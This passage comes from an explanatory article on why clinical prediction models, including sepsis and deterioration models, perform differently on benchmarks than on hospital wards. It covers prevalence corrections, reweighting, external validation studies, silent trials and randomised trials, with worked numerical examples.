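Even the 7.5% figure differs from the rate on a real ward. The eligibility rules kept fewer than half of the 65,366 stays in the database and excluded patients who went on a ventilator in their first 12 hours. The figure also counts whole stays, while the model predicts whether ventilation will begin within the next 24 hours. A patient who goes on a ventilator at hour 60 counts as a "yes" for the whole stay but a "no" at hours 6, 12, 18 and 24, so the share of patients for whom "yes" is the correct answer at any given moment is lower.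 The builder should therefore measure prevalence in a natural cohort at the times when the hospital would run the model.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, measured how prevalence affected 11 systems entered in RARE25, a competition to find early cancerous changes in images of the gullet. The patients had Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet's lining that raises the risk of cancer. About 12% of the 26,408 test images showed early cancerous changes. With its threshold set to catch 90% of these, the best system was right in 32% of its alerts (its positive predictive value). The team then resampled the images to give 100 normal ones for each abnormal one, a ratio they consider realistic for routine check-ups. The best system's positive predictive value fell to 3.5%, and no system reached 4%.

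The formula predicts almost the same fall. If 32% of alerts are correct at 12% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, the system raises false alerts on about 27% of normal images. With 100 normal images per abnormal one, that gives a positive predictive value of 3.3%. The agreement is close because the resampling kept every normal image and drew the abnormal ones from the same pool, so only the prevalence changed.

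Prevalence also affected which system ranked first on one common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. On the full test set, a system from the German Cancer Research Center came first. In the resampled sets, a system from the University of Tokyo came first 58% of the time and the German one at most 0.4% of the time. When abnormal images are rare, this measure depends heavily on how many normal images receive the highest scores.

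### Correcting a risk estimate for a new prevalence

Prevalence also affects the risk estimates themselves. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 80% is odds of 4. A patient's odds of having a condition are the product of two factors. One is the odds for an average patient, which come from the prevalence. The other is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the patient's features are among people with the condition than among people without it. To move an estimate to a place with another prevalence, a builder replaces the first factor and keeps the second:

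new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

For example, suppose a model trained on a half-and-half mix gives a patient a risk of 80%. The prevalence odds are 1 in that mix and 0.081 at 7.5% prevalence, so the patient's odds fall from 4 to 0.32, a risk of about 24%.

The old prevalence in this formula is the prevalence in the data behind the model's estimates, usually its training data. It is easy to use the benchmark's prevalence by mistake. A model trained on a natural cohort already gives estimates suited to a ward, and testing it on a half-and-half benchmark does not change them. Its estimates should look too low on the benchmark, because the outcome is more common there than in the natural cohort. A language model has no known training prevalence for most outcomes, so the builder has to compare its estimates with actual outcomes in a natural sample.

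The correction is valid only if patients with the condition have the same distribution of features in the benchmark and the hospital, and patients without it do too. The likelihood ratios are then the same in both. The formula raises or lowers every estimate but keeps their order, so AUROC doesn't change.

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) added this correction to models that estimate how likely a patient's infection is to resist an antibiotic, before the laboratory has tested the bacteria. The models were trained at three of four US medical centres and applied at the fourth, with each centre left out in turn. The correction reduced calibration error, the average gap between the estimated and observed frequencies, from a mean of 0.044 to 0.033, and it helped in 15 of 20 comparisons. In the five comparisons where the prevalence differed by at least three percentage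 points, the error fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

The evidence is encouraging but modest. The team used the fourth centre's actual resistance rate, which a hospital could only estimate in advance from past results. In another test, they resampled patients to create a resistance rate of 40%, and the correction cut the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. The resampling kept the patients within each class the same by design, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real hospitals meet this condition.

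Before using the correction, a builder needs to know why the prevalence differs. Suppose that one hospital has more deaths because it admits more patients with high lactate, and that a patient with a lactate of 5 mmol/L is at the same risk there as anywhere else. The model's estimate for that patient is already right, and the correction would make it too high. Now suppose that a resistant strain of bacteria is spreading near a hospital, so that patients with the same recorded values more often have resistant infections there. The old estimates are too low, and the correction is needed. Prevalence is higher in both hospitals, but the builder can tell the two cases apart by comparing the model's average estimate with the observed rate in a recent sample of the hospital's own patients.

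### When the patients themselves differ

AUROC compares patients who have the outcome with patients who don't, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. If a model's AUROC differs between a benchmark and a ward by more than chance would explain, the patients in at least one of these groups must differ between the two settings, or the hospital must record them differently. Several ways of choosing benchmark cases make the patients within a group differ from those on the ward.

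Testing a model on severe cases and clean controls makes it look better than it is. Suppose a model raises alerts on a ward at these invented rates.

| Patients | Share of their class on the ward | Share who get an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Will deteriorate, plainly ill | 50% | 95% |
| Will deteriorate, mildly ill | 50% | 50% |
| Will not deteriorate, well | 75% | 2% |
| Will not deteriorate, ill with something else | 25% | 30% |

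A benchmark with only the plainly ill patients and the well controls would give a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. For a yes-or-no alert, AUROC is the average of these two, or 0.965. Using the prevalence formula with a prevalence of 7.5%, the builder would expect 79% of alerts to be correct. On the ward, sensitivity is 72.5%, specificity is 91%, AUROC is 0.82 and only 40% of alerts are correct. Most of the gap between 79% and 40% comes from using only well controls. If the benchmark included the mildly ill patients but kept only the well controls, the builder would still expect 75% of alerts to be correct.

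Matching usually has the opposite effect. In the age example from the second section, matching lowered a model's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.5, and changing the prevalence would not restore it, because the benchmark no longer contains the age difference. Zeng and Zhang's AUROC of about 0.54 likewise applies to patients matched on age, sex and type of unit. The model might rank patients in an unmatched ward somewhat better. To find out, a researcher would have to run it on a random sample of the 27,023 eligible stays.

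Real hospitals differ in similar ways. When Wong and colleagues validated Epic's updated sepsis model at four health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
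| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, so if only the prevalence differed, alerts would be correct less often at MetroHealth. With Michigan's specificity and MetroHealth's prevalence, the formula gives 6%, but the observed figure was 20%. Wong and colleagues suggest that large referral hospitals such as Michigan treat more complex patients, and that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay. At Michigan 39% of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth. Michigan's patients also received a median of 93 predictions each, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, so Michigan's patients without sepsis had more chances to cross the threshold.

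The thresholds also show that the same score means different things at different hospital systems. Each had tuned the model on its own past patients, and a score of 20 would have raised an alert at Michigan but not at the other three.

### Reweighting the lactate example

The strata in the invented lactate example allow a more detailed correction than a single prevalence does. The builder knows each stratum's share of the ward from the number of eligible patients recorded before sampling. The builder then tests whether two models correctly ask for urgent review, judging them against the rule's label. All the numbers are made up.

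| Stratum | Share of benchmark | Share of ward | Model 1 errors | Model 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate only | 25% | 3% | 40% | 10% |
| Both signs | 25% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Low pressure only | 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Neither sign | 25% | 85% | 2% | 8% |

To get an overall error rate, the builder multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share and adds the results. On the benchmark, Model 1 is wrong in (40 + 5 + 10 + 2)/4 = 14.25% of cases and Model 2 in 9.5%. On the ward, the calculation for Model 1 is

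0.03 × 40% + 0.02 × 5% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.0%,

and the same sum for Model 2 gives 8.3%. Model 2 is better on the benchmark and Model 1 on the ward, although neither model has changed its answer to any case.

Both rankings are correct for their own mix of patients. Model 1 misses 40% of the patients with high lactate and normal blood pressure, which is the fault the benchmark was built to find. This has little effect on its overall performance on the ward because these patients are rare there. Model 2 misses far fewer of them but raises false alarms on 8% of the patients with neither sign, who make up most of the ward.

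A hospital choosing between the models should look at the kinds of error as well as the totals. Among 1,000 ward patients, Model 1 would miss 23 who needed review and raise 17 false alarms. Model 2 would miss 15 and raise 68 false alarms. Model 2 would catch eight more patients but raise 51 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a patient is worse than about six false alarms. Most clinicians would find that trade reasonable if the missed patients might die.

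The ranking also depends on the ward. In a unit with sicker patients, where the four shares were 15%, 10%, 25% and 50% in table order, Model 1 would be wrong in 10.0% of cases and Model 2 in 9.0%.

#### The margin of error after reweighting

Reweighting makes some cases count far more than others. With 100 cases per stratum, the 95% margin of error on the reweighted score is

1.96 × √(sum over strata of share² × *p*(1 − *p*)/100),

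where *p* is the model's error rate in the stratum. For Model 1 this gives 4.0% ± 2.4 points. The stratum with neither sign contributes about 93% of the variance (the quantity under the square root), and Model 1 made only two errors there. With four errors instead of two, the ward estimate would rise from 4.0% to 5.7%. The formula is also only approximate with so few errors, and the true range extends further above the estimate than below it.

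The margin for Model 2 is ± 4.6 points. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the difference between them on the ward would be 4.3 ± 5.2 points, so a real benchmark of this size could give only suggestive evidence of the reversal. Comparing the models case by case would be more precise if they tended to fail on the same patients. The easiest way to narrow the margins is to add patients with neither sign, since there are plenty of them. With 400 of these patients instead of 100, the margin for Model 1 would shrink to ± 1.3 points.

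A natural sample of 400 patients drawn at random from the ward would include about 12 with high lactate alone. It would estimate Model 1's overall error rate with a margin of ± 1.9 points, slightly narrower than the reweighted benchmark's. But the margin on the model's 40% error rate for those 12 patients would be about ± 28 points, compared with ± 10 for the 100 such patients in the benchmark. A builder who wants precise estimates of both rates needs both designs, or a benchmark with many more ordinary patients.

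Reweighting also has limits that more cases would not remove. The shares apply only to patients who met the inclusion rules, so the 4.0% excludes those without a recent lactate result and those already on a vasopressor. The cases in each stratum must be a random sample of the ward's patients in that stratum. Another hospital can substitute its own shares only if its patients within each stratum are similar to the original ward's. This is doubtful for lactate, because a hospital that tests half of its patients will probably have quite different people in the high-lactate strata than one that tests a tenth. Edited cases can't be reweighted because they don't represent any share of a ward's patients.

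### What happened when models moved to other hospitals

Researchers can check all this directly by running a model on another hospital's patients, called external validation, but they rarely do so in intensive care. Rockenschaub and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of models that predict acute deterioration from routine records. Only 84 (14.7%) had tested the model on data from elsewhere.

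Among the 82 that reported AUROC, the score fell by an average of 0.037 at the new site. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the comparisons, with a largest fall of 0.391, and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Rockenschaub and colleagues attribute these gains to differences between the patients, because moving a model does not improve it. The same differences must also account for some of the losses, so the average reflects both how well models transfer and how hard the new patients are to predict.

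The average probably understates the problem, because researchers who test a model elsewhere may have designed it to transfer, and AUROC ignores calibration and the timing of alerts. Rockenschaub and colleagues point to a 2019 sepsis competition in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the models scored worse on timely warnings than if they had made no predictions. In 36 of the 84 studies, MIMIC and eICU were the only sources of data, so much of the evidence on transfer comes from one Boston hospital and one group of US hospitals.

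They recommend also training a model on the new hospital's data to get a rough upper limit on how well any model could perform there. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard had done this in *Peeking into a black box* (2022) for the model that Harutyunyan and colleagues built to predict death in hospital.

| Model and test patients | AUROC | Deaths identified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested in Boston | 0.861 | 25.5% |
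| Trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | 0.827 | 18.6% |
| Trained and tested at Stanford | 0.872 | 18.4% |

The Stanford patients were no harder to rank, since a model trained on them did at least as well as the Boston model did on Boston patients. The Boston model's fall to 0.827 therefore reflects poor transfer. This may be partly because parts of the coma score were missing for about 14% of the Stanford stays and 1% of the Boston ones. The models identified a low share of deaths everywhere, and retraining did not raise it.

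The prevalence correction also fails in this case because the two hospitals differed in more than prevalence. Death was rarer at Stanford (10.2%) than in the Boston training data (13.5%), so the correction would have lowered every estimate. But the Boston model's estimates at Stanford were already too low, averaging 7.0%.

Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known example of a model that did badly outside its developer's tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases and flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. On a benchmark where half the hospitalisations involved sepsis,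 the same sensitivity and specificity would have made 66% of the alerts correct.

Different labels explain part of the gap with Epic's figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Tuttle and colleagues note that the old model's AUROC in outside studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Patients, labels and scoring methods all varied between those studies, so no single study's figure would predict the model's performance at another hospital.

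### Estimating the error before a hospital has outcomes

A hospital considering a model usually has records of its own patients but no outcomes matched to the model's predictions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a way to estimate the model's error there in advance. The method accounts both for differences between the new hospital's patients and the original hospital's, and for the fact that even the original hospital recorded some outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test. If the outcome is a high troponin, for example, which indicates heart damage, it is unknown for patients who never had a troponin test.

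The basic idea extends the reweighting of the lactate strata to many features at once. Each tested patient at the old hospital counts in proportion to

To estimate a model's error rate at a new hospital from its benchmark results, we can weight each benchmark patient by (how common similar patients are at the new hospital / how common they are at the old one) × (1 / the chance that the old hospital tests such a patient).

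Suppose patients over 80 make up 10% of the old hospital and 20% of the new one, and the old hospital tests half of them. Each tested patient over 80 then counts 2 × 2 = 4 times. This simple weighting is unstable because a few patients with very large weights can dominate the result. Ulichney and Coston instead use the patients' features to predict the model's error for everyone at the new hospital, and use the weighted patients only to correct those predictions. Small mistakes in the weights then matter much less.

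The method rests on four assumptions:

- Doctors' decisions to test depend only on facts in the data.
- Patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.
- Every kind of patient at the new hospital also occurs reasonably often at the old one.

They tested it on eICU, with one hospital as the source and three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. The first experiment used simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their estimate was the least biased at all three hospitals, although at one of them a simpler method that ignored selective testing had a similar overall error. The second experiment used real outcomes, including high troponin and low blood oxygen. For low blood oxygen at one new hospital, and for a blood marker of heart strain at two, the error measured at the source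 hospital was significantly lower than their estimate for the new hospital. A hospital that relied on the source figure would probably have underestimated the error, but nobody can confirm this without outcomes for the untested patients.

When Ulichney and Coston violated the first or second assumption in simulations, every method became biased, including their own. Lactate testing probably violates the first assumption, since Delord's data suggest that doctors order the test partly because of things they see at the bedside and never record.

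Ulichney and Coston's second assumption is that patients with the same features have the same risk everywhere. The prevalence correction relies on the reverse, that patients with the same outcome have the same mix of features everywhere. When prevalence differs between two hospitals, both assumptions can hold only if the features completely determine the outcome. They never do in real records, so a benchmark builder has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth.

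### What only use on a ward can show

A benchmark with one case per patient cannot show how many alerts staff would receive in a day, because that depends on how often the model runs and how long patients stay. In the 2021 Michigan study, the old model flagged about 22 hospitalisations a day, fewer than three of them with sepsis. The updated model runs every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every prediction above the threshold separately, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Over the whole stay the figure was four to eight. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

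A hospital can count alerts safely in a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but staff do not see its output, so it can't affect treatment or outcomes. The trial uses the hospital's live data, with its delays and gaps. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial in 2024 at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and researchers compared the stored predictions with the actual stays.

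In discussing silent trials, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in *Artificial intelligence in context*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that these trials have received less attention than either computer testing or formal clinical evaluation. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found huge variation in how researchers run the trials and in what they measure. A hospital may therefore be unable to compare figures from two silent trials of the same model.

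A silent trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to alerts. An alert helps only if it is correct, if staff have not already noticed the problem and if they act on it. The 2021 Michigan study measured the first two conditions. Of the 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, 843 involved sepsis, and antibiotics were late or missing in only 183 of those. Alerts could therefore have prompted earlier treatment in at most one flagged hospitalisation in 38. Scores on stored records also cannot show whether clinicians would have noticed that one among the other 37.

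Researchers have to compare care with and without the model to measure its effect on patients. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes two main designs. A before-and-after study compares patients treated before and after the model's introduction, so other changes in care over that time can distort the result. A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not. Randomising wards makes more sense than randomising patients, because a nurse who learns from alerts on some patients will probably treat the others differently too. The review concludes that such evidence on sepsis models is still scarce.

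Randomised trials of AI are more common elsewhere in medicine. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) covers 86 trials, 81% of which reported a positive result on their main measure. Many of the trials tested systems that read medical images, where a doctor can check the output at once, so the success rate may not carry over to warnings about intensive care patients. Few commercial products have been tested this way. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, only three of which had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

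One reason for the shortage is that an effect on deaths is hard to detect. If the old sepsis model had led staff to treat all 183 late-treated patients sooner, and this had saved one in ten of them, there would have been about 18 fewer deaths among 38,455 hospitalisations, lowering the death rate by 0.05 percentage points. In the newer Michigan data, 0.6% of patients died in hospital. At that rate, a trial that randomised individual patients would need several hundred thousand in each group to detect such a difference reliably, and one that randomised wards would need more. Trials can instead measure time to antibiotics, which needs far fewer patients, but faster treatment of patients without sepsis would also count as an improvement unless researchers analysed them separately.
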